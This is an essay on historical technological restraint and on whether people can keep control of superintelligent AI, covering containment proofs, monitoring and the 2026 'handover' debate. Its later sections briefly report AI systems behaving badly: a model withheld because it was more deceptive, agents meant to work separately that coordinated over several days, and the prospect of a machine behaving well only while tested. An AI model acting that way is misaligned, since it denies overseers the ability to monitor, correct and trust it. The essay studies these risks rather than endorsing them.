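Nobody has yet studied an AI company that decided to stop its work, but governments, companies and scientists have stopped, or tried to stop, work on other technologies. Vinge argued that a ban merely lets somebody else get the technology first. Barnett and colleagues say that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if the technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage. Both claims apply to the past as well as the future, so past cases can be evidence against them.

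### What counts as giving something up

To count as an example of a society giving up such a technology, a case has to meet three conditions. The technology must have been feasible, or close enough that a serious effort would probably have produced it. Somebody must have stood to gain a great deal from it. And a decision must have stopped or delayed it, rather than its cost or a failure to make it work.

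AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of cases by the group that Katja Grace founded, uses a narrower definition. It includes only people who passed up something valuable because of harm that "wouldn't directly affect that actor." This fits a factory owner who lives upwind of the factory's pollution. Giving up superintelligence would require less altruism, since a developer who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares expects to die along with everyone else.

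Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, covers a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He describes radiological "death dust," which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to build a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but never did. Maas has collected about 160 possible examples in all.

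Some of the cases do not show a society giving up a technology that offered large advantages. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, because nobody had thought of it. The Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s, but the program had fallen well short of its goals. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas warns in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, a forum version of the essay, that many of the cases need more analysis, and says he is not yet convinced restraint is the right strategy for AI.

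### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, the United States announced that it would end its offensive biological weapons program, and it destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Britain proposed a treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids member countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

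Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) reports that American and Soviet negotiators cut the research ban and site inspections from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. At the end of 1971, months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including reserve factories that could have begun making thousands of tons of germs and toxins within a year of an order. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest such program ever.

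In 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the West learned the details of the Soviet program only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the program, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to end it, but Russia has kept its three main military laboratories closed to outsiders. The US State Department (2025) judges that Russia and North Korea, both parties to the convention, still have offensive biological weapons programs.

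This is a failure of enforcement, but it is poor evidence that rivalry leaves states no choice. The Americans may have given up very little, because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but so did the Soviet Union. The two rivals had much the same scientists, arsenals and fears but made opposite decisions, so their situation alone can't explain what either of them did.

The Americans also made their restraint harder to believe. Until mid-1971, they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that they were secretly continuing the program. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and concluded that this had not influenced the Soviet decision. It was still a strange message to send, because the treaty had no inspectors and would depend on Soviet trust.

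### Nuclear weapons

Kennedy (1963), speaking when four countries had nuclear weapons, said in *The President's News Conference* that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Carl Robichaud, a grant-maker in nuclear security, quotes Healey in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* and cites a review of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, most of which treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable.

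*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa, the only one of the ten no longer armed, built six warheads and then dismantled them. So 14 countries considered the bomb without starting a program, and seven started one but never finished. Not all of those seven stopped by choice, since United Nations inspectors destroyed Iraq's program after the 1991 Gulf War.

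Robichaud thinks most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it, and that other governments worked hard to influence those decisions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on a list of items they would sell only under international inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect allies who went without the bomb. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud suggests that a shared norm may have mattered more than any of these measures, because inspections still depend largely on what a country agrees to show.

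Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of prevention, with good reason. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council built the bomb, and no agreement kept the arsenals small. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 warheads between them. Many of the countries that chose not to build the bomb also had a partial substitute in an ally's promise to use its own on their behalf.

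A formal security guarantee doesn't explain why Sweden gave up a serious nuclear weapons program, because Sweden was neutral and had no such guarantee. Great Decisions (2026), a guide to American foreign policy, describes the limits on nuclear weapons as "a voluntary act of concerted national self-restriction" that countries observe because they feel safer with it. This is the stag hunt with nearly two hundred countries as players. The arrangement may therefore not last, and the guide warns that a new round of proliferation could follow if countries stop feeling safe. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assistance and security assurances, and Russia later invaded it.

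Which description fits superintelligence depends on how many builders it takes to cause a disaster. A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody launches it, so nine owners are much less dangerous than 25. If a single superintelligence could escape its owner and kill everyone, a treaty that limited the number of builders to nine would be useless. It would help greatly if the danger came mainly from careless latecomers, or if the nine accepted inspectors.

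### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had produced a cloned sheep, Dolly. No credible report of a cloned child has followed. Dozens of countries forbid cloning people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called on all member states to do so, although the United States has no federal law against it.

Barnett and colleagues are right that human cloning would benefit a government too slowly, since clones of its best physicists would need at least 25 years before they could do research. But a clinic could profit from cloning much sooner. Companies already charge around $50,000 to clone a dead dog, and some bereaved parents would presumably pay much more for a child. Doctors built a large industry out of in vitro fertilization, which also horrified many people when the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978. So clinics did stand to gain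 quickly from human cloning, though not in a way that would have forced rivals to copy them.

A better objection is that cloning people safely may not have been feasible. When Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep, they had implanted embryos in 63 surrogate mothers to get two monkeys that lived. Doctors can't accept such losses in people, as a company that clones dogs can in animals. Researchers might have made the method safer by practicing on people, but ethics rules forbade that too. Cloning is therefore a real case of restraint, though it is hard to tell how much of the restraint was due to the rules and how much to the danger.

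Editing the genes of embryos was more tempting, since by the mid-2010s many laboratories had a cheap tool for it. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born afterward. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and China added a ban to its criminal law.

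He Jiankui's experiment shows that a small team can break a limit that depends on professional disapproval, even without its government's approval. But the punishment was severe, scientists almost everywhere condemned him, and other laboratories did not rush to follow. A law can keep a practice rare even if it doesn't prevent the first case. For gene editing, keeping the practice rare achieves most of what people wanted, because the birth of three edited children does not by itself cause more embryos to be edited.

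### Power stations, sunlight and fast airplanes

Grace's group, AI Impacts, has studied three other cases closely. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates the value of what people gave up in each.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements |
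| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who opposed experiments |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics boards, which get blamed for harm but not for delay |

The temptation was smaller than these numbers suggest, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says it is unclear whether Pfizer would have earned more by having a covid vaccine sooner, and that the temptation in such cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they have more reason to resist a limit.

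Nuclear power also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a society gave up a technology by choice or because of its cost. Italy and Germany plainly chose to give it up. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. The United States has no such nationwide ban, but AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs there to safety regulation. An American utility may cancel a reactor because it is too expensive, but regulators helped to make it so. The ready supply of other fuels explains how Italy could give up nuclear power, but not why France, which could buy the same fuels, got most of its electricity from reactors.

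The restriction on nuclear power also reinforced itself. In the early years, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by the same fraction. From about 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had less practice and the savings stopped. A limit on selling AI might not reinforce itself in this way, because a company can learn a good deal from a model it never releases.

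Geoengineering comes closer to the situation that worries Vinge, because one rich country could probably do it alone. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Opponents have objected that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also stopped many of the experiments that might test its safety. For about three decades, few climate scientists would even discuss it. Then in 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A few hundred specialists can therefore hold back a field for a generation by disapproving of it, although one respected colleague may be able to end that restraint.

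Supersonic airliners failed mostly because they were uneconomical, and only partly because governments refused them. Congress cut off funding for Boeing's design in 1971, and two years later American regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Britain and France built the Concorde anyway, and the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, retiring the last in 2003, and the Tupolev carried passengers for less than a year. Both aircraft burned too much fuel for the few people they could carry, though the ban on flying over land took away routes that might have helped. Vinge's warning about bans held here, since other countries built the aircraft, but they gained very little from them.

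### Ozone and encryption

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the agreement, and production of these chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Anybody with the right instruments can measure the air, which also helped. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen again.

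Substitutes made this much easier, but manufacturers had not finished developing some of the important ones when governments signed the agreement. They finished because the agreement guaranteed them a market. This is stronger support for Drago's view that people can create substitutes than his example of solar power, because here governments agreed to the limit before some of the substitutes were ready.

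The American attempt to restrict encryption largely failed. In the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so nobody could export it without a license. In 1991 a programmer named Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, and copies were soon circulating abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Meanwhile, his supporters printed the program as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting investigators decrypt them. Hardly anyone bought it, and by 2000 the government had abandoned most of its export limits.

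Barnett and colleagues rightly treat the United States' attempt to restrict the spread of strong encryption as a failure. They also cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated. But no country in either case had agreed to give up the technology. The United States and Britain used these technologies themselves and wanted to keep them from others. These cases show how hard it is to preserve a lead, which should trouble Amodei more than it troubles people who want everyone to stop.

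The encryption program PGP was a file that anyone could copy, which made the ban on exporting it hard to enforce. A finished AI model is also a file, so once it leaked, a ban on owning it would be about as hard to enforce. Training a new model is easier to restrict because it requires a large data center, much as enriching uranium requires a large plant. A limit on AI would therefore have to take effect before the training finished.

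### Forgotten refusals and hidden violations

Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have shown restraint. They remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed, but few know about the weapons that somebody decided not to build. Those who do tend to assume that these weapons would never have worked.

Sometimes, though, it wouldn't have. At the highest ratio of yield to weight that American designers ever achieved, about 5.2 kilotons per kilogram, Teller's bomb would have weighed

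10,000,000 / 5.2 ≈ 1.9 million kilograms

or 1,900 metric tons, several times the weight of the largest loaded aircraft. Leaving it on the drawing board gave up very little. Unbuilt technologies never have to live up to what their inventors promised, so a list of them probably overstates how much people have sacrificed.

Secret violations also make the list overstate how often societies have shown restraint. Someone counting successful treaties in 1980 would have included the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the Soviet Union was secretly running the largest biological weapons program in history at the time. People who look for cases of restraint will also find more of them than people who don't.

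Nobody knows how large these errors are, so we can't assume they cancel out. To work out how often restraint succeeds, one would need a list of every technology that anybody seriously tried to stop, including the failed attempts, and no such list exists. A handful of well-documented cases can still disprove the claim that restraint never succeeds, even if those cases aren't typical.

### Two companies that withheld models

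AI companies withheld finished models twice in 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

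OpenAI made the other decision itself. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, a safety chief at the company, said the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a system does what people intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble sticking to tasks it was permitted to do.

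Both cases meet the test. The models worked, they were worth a great deal of money, and a decision kept them from customers. The first shows that a government can take the most advanced systems off the market with a law it already has. The second shows that a company will sometimes give up sales while its competitors keep selling. (OpenAI had a commercial reason as well, because customers don't want to pay for an assistant that deceives them.)

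Even so, withholding one model is far easier than halting a field. Customers who lost a model could use a rival's, so nobody had to do without AI. The researchers kept their chips, data and knowledge, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A company can also withhold a model from the public while using it to help design the next one, work that might lead to an intelligence explosion. To halt the field, every leading developer would have to stop training more capable models, which neither decision required.

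### Delay, limits and permanent refusal

The evidence is strongest that societies have delayed technologies. Climate scientists put off research on geoengineering for a generation, and more than twenty countries that considered nuclear weapons still don't have them. It is more doubtful that people could delay AI for as long. Maas finds that countries tended to give up a technology on their own when it was a long way off, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing to sell in the meantime. They also tended to do so when one institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. Several companies are developing AI and selling products at every stage, so a long delay would probably require an agreement.

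Agreements to limit a technology have worked best when inspectors had something physical to look for and powerful countries wanted to enforce the rules. Uranium plants are large, and banned chemicals can be detected in the air, but germs in a freezer and programs on a disk are much easier to hide. Robichaud notes that even with nuclear weapons, it took three decades and several alarms to turn a weak treaty into a strict one. He finds this encouraging because weak first rules can improve, though it is less encouraging if superintelligence is only a few years away.

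Permanent refusal has almost no support, because no modern case has lasted long enough. The ban on human cloning has apparently held for 29 years since Dolly. Suppose that each year there had been a 10 percent chance of somebody breaking it. The chance of getting through 29 years would have been

0.9²⁹ ≈ 5 percent

which is low but not absurd. So the record rules out an annual risk much above 10 percent and says little about anything lower. Yet a risk of only 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of a violation within a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to be below 0.07 percent, and nobody could establish that from a few decades of good behavior.

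A few decades of history also can't show that refusal must eventually fail, and Bostrom was right to call his version of that claim a conjecture. Most people who want to stop AI development don't need to settle whether refusal can last forever because, like the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence, they aren't asking for a permanent stop. Whether a stop of a few decades would be enough depends on how hard it is to control a machine more capable than the people who built it.

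## Whether people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves

Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Its owners would want to check that it was docile before relying on it. In 2021 six researchers proved that no method of checking can work for every program. Much of the press took this to mean that nobody could ever make a superintelligence safe.

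### The proof that no checker is perfect

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. He proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

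Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this result from finishing to harm:

1. Suppose a checker could take any program and its input and always work out, in a finite time, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs forever.
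4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since T can be any program, the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tries the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Anyone who could certify the program as harmless would therefore have proved the conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

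Alfonseca and colleagues apply the proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and "allows it otherwise."

A guard who may turn away any program he is unsure about doesn't need a perfect checker. He could refuse every program that contains an instruction to open the safe, including the Goldbach program. He would turn away some harmless programs but never admit a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate, and their proof doesn't rule out that all of those errors would be needless refusals. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives a similar dilemma from Gödel's incompleteness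 theorem, in which a verifier will either fail to certify some safe systems or issue false certificates. A cautious developer could accept the first outcome, as long as some useful systems still passed.

### Building only what people can check

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made a related reply within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that developers need to check only the program they mean to run, and can write it so that it is easy to check. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

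Alfonseca and colleagues had expected this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but think that a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. CSER answers that being able to run any program is different from running programs at random. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but mostly chooses ones that serve a purpose.

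Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest how to build an AI system whose safety can be checked. Developers would start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They would still have infinitely many systems to choose from. They could also add a "judge" program that checks each output and replaces any faulty one with a harmless one. This works only if the AI stops after a fixed number of steps and the judge is right. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty. The impossibility proof treats harm as a single labeled instruction, but the same output, such as a chemistry lesson, can be harmful or harmless depending on who reads it.

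A developer could instead check an ordinary neural network by trying every possible input, since the network always finishes and its input has a fixed length. An input of 300 bits is shorter than forty letters of text. Checking all of them would take

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests

which is about ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Limiting how long programs may run doesn't make checking them much faster. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run only for a fixed time, a checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some of them. So in the worst case, reading a program in advance is no faster than running it in a sealed environment and watching. He also measured how often hard-to-check programs arise by generating 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed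 30 percent of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the hard cases come from adversaries and seldom arise by chance.

This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about a superintelligence trying to escape, because it could behave well for as long as anybody was testing it. Restrictions would have to be in place before such a machine existed, and the leading companies don't build their models this way. They choose a design and the training data, and then an automatic process sets billions of numbers that nobody can read as a program. Although the proof doesn't rule out a controllable superintelligence, the replies to it don't show that anyone can build one. Nobody knows whether a program can be capable enough to count as a superintelligence and still simple enough for people to check.

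For now, developers mostly rely on watching what their systems do, and this is getting harder. According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had been in contact and coordinated over several days. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning they write down. OpenAI could still shut its agents down in July, but people were already losing track of what these systems were doing.

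### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much broader claim than the proof supports. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence," and concludes that it can't. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four kinds of control the passenger might have.

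| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

People who keep explicit control of a machine are not safe, because they can give it foolish or malicious orders. They may be safe if they delegate decisions to the machine, but then it is in charge. Yampolskiy infers that nobody can have both control and safety.

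The dilemma is real at the two extremes, but people can combine the kinds of control in between. A passenger might let the car choose where to stop but keep a brake that overrides it. The brake would make the car a little less safe, since the passenger might use it badly, but most people would probably accept that. Yampolskiy answers that when extinction is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety." Small risks add up across many systems, as they do over many years. If each of a thousand systems had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping control, at least one would probably escape. He is right to worry about this if a single escape would kill everyone. But if people and other machines could contain an escaped system, people could survive many small failures and learn from them.

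Yampolskiy also complains that researchers have spent years trying to control AI without first showing that the problem has a solution. But he quotes his opponents at length, and some of their replies are good. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, so a single working design would refute it. He is not an optimist, but he said he would feel relaxed about the problem if people had 200 years to solve it and no penalty for failing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, adds that a proof of impossibility would itself be useful. Nobody wants to build a machine that will turn on its builders, so such a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to. If Yampolskiy is right, people have a stronger reason to prevent superintelligence, and his argument does not support the view that they can't.

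### Losing control without a revolt

People can lose control without any machine disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated betrayal by machines.

One argument is that economies and governments serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and because both systems need people's work. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. A state that relies on taxes from people's work has to keep those people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If machines do the work, the state no longer has that reason to look after people. People's deliberate influence also weakens, because they have less money to spend and nobody suffers when they strike.

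People could lose control of machines without anyone intending it, through steps that each make sense to the people who take them. A bank might begin by letting an AI system recommend loans while an officer decides. The officer sometimes overrules it, usually for the worse, so the bank stops asking for the officer's approval. Competitors that keep their officers take longer to answer and lose customers. Ten years later, hardly anyone in the industry can judge a loan, and the regulator uses AI too, because its staff can't keep up otherwise.

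People could stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy is for, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend, as the bank's system did, would not be enough.

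How fast this happens depends on how much companies gain by giving up human oversight. Suppose companies that do so begin with a tenth of a market. To reach nine tenths, they must grow 81-fold relative to the others. If they grow 5 percent a year faster, that takes 90 years, but at 20 percent it takes 24. Other companies would copy them, which would shorten both periods. Still, if the advantage were small, there would be plenty of time for a political response.

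Oil states are a partial test of the argument about governments, because they too can pay their bills without taxing many workers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the economic need for them, though Norway has only been tested for about half a century, and its government still needs people for nearly everything else.

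Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out the people who would fight back. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and the harm never provokes anyone to stop it. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He can imagine a conflict between people whose income depends on the AI industry and people who have lost their work to it. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity," and thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause one before any such machine exists.

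American opinion gives Jedlička some support. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed having a data center built in their community. Jedlička also lists hunger strikes against AI companies and the contract that Hollywood's writers won in 2023, which limits how studios may use AI.

Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to become powerless without a struggle. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the striking writers won because the studios needed scripts. A strike gives workers power only while their employer can't replace them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to become able to do so. According to Jedlička, they also assume that security forces with AI could suppress a revolution. So the two accounts differ mainly over whether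 people will resist while they are still needed. Resistance doesn't guarantee control, since a violent conflict over AI might leave even fewer people in charge.

### The dispute over handing over

In November 2026 a public argument began over whether people should give up control on purpose. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

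Mills traced the idea partly to Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary if the enemies of democracies used them first. But Mills also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge," even if people made worse decisions.

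Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future," and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea."

Amodei answered within hours. Castro reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He opposes letting AI govern society but often favors letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products." Axios stood by its report.

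The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks, though he did point to earlier essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thought Axios had been uncharitable. That seems fair, since wanting AI to do tasks such as driving cars is different from proposing that it should rule. Amodei's complaint about his rivals is also reasonable. OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, are building systems that take over more and more human work, and neither Altman's remarks nor Wang's explain how people would stay in charge of those systems.

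Amodei's distinction between tasks and powers works for one car or one drug, but not for gradual disempowerment, which consists entirely of handing over tasks. If courts, banks and ministries each let AI do their work from beginning to end, a country could hand over most of its government without voting to do so. Autonomous weapons are also hard to classify, because deciding when to kill is both a task and one of the gravest powers a state has.

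### Whether there is another plan

Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says he does not share it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who dislikes the idea but sees no alternative "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point." He considers a handover much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

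The employee thinks that because nobody can stop superintelligence, nobody can avoid handing control to it. The second claim may be right if the first is, but he is helping to make the first one true.

Scott Alexander is more hopeful about handing over control. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of its benevolence, which is again the problem of checking, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent. People would also need more certainty than Alexander's condition suggests, because they might be unable to correct a mistake about a machine with that much power.

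Mowshowitz rejects handing control to AI, but he thinks no AI company has a better idea, and he sums up the industry's position as "The Plan is No Plan." He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a more definite proposal, which is to use AI to monitor AI and to keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead of dangerous ones to hold them in check. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks that people will lose control on the current path, and that his approach needs a limit on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set. Amodei's speed limit might provide one. That would give people more time to prepare, but Mowshowitz's criticism still holds on one point, because neither proposal explains how people would stay in control of a machine far more capable than all of them together.

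Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, makes the more modest proposal that companies report to the government how much of their own research they have automated. This would make a handover easier to notice, though it would not prevent one.

### Whether a handover would be a choice

People often hand over power without losing control. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates because they expect the bank to do it better. The bank can defy the government of the day, but the handover remains a choice because parliament can change the law and take the power back.

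A superintelligence might honor a promise to step down, but people would also need to be able to manage without it. If it had run hospitals and power grids for thirty years, there might be nobody left who knew how to run them, and voting to take them back would lead to chaos. Weizenbaum described this kind of dependence in 1972. To keep the choice open, people would have to keep training and paying doctors and engineers they didn't strictly need, and competition tends to eliminate that sort of expense.

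The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would end it. People can have good reasons for other permanent choices, but permanently handing control to machines would go further than selling oneself, since it would also bind people who have not been born. Defenders can reply that every generation binds the next in some ways, such as by burning coal or starting wars, and that a wise machine might leave our descendants freer than we would. But such a machine could also leave them free to dismiss it, so the handover would not need to be permanent.

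It also matters who decides to hand control to machines. If most people voted for it after a long debate, with a real alternative and a way to reverse the decision, they would be using their control. But if a few companies let it happen because each was afraid of falling behind, the rest of humanity would have lost control without choosing to give it up, even if the machines then treated everyone well.

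## Whether inevitability would excuse the people who build it

Companies that lose control of AI because each feared falling behind may say afterward that nobody could have stopped it. Even if superintelligence was coming whatever any of them chose, people would still have designed it, approved the training runs and paid for the chips. They would need an excuse if it turned out badly. Philosophers and judges have seldom fully accepted similar excuses for revolutions, weapons and shipwrecks.

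### Berlin and Carr

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that if impersonal forces such as class, race or the spirit of an age fixed everything people did, blaming a tyrant would make no more sense than blaming an earthquake. In "Historical Inevitability," a lecture he published in 1954, he attacked the habit of explaining events by such forces. He argued that hardly anyone really believes in determinism, because a person who did would have to give up most of the words we use to judge one another. He didn't try to prove determinism false. He also suspected that people like the doctrine because it gives them an alibi, as Weizenbaum later said of computer scientists.

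E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, thought Berlin had confused explaining an action with excusing it. In *What Is History?*, Carr imagines that a colleague named Smith, who normally makes small talk, suddenly starts ranting at you. You look for a cause, such as trouble with his wife, but finding one doesn't commit you to saying that he did nothing wrong, because "cause and moral responsibility are different categories." Carr adds that criminologists study the causes of crime without supposing that this excuses the criminals.

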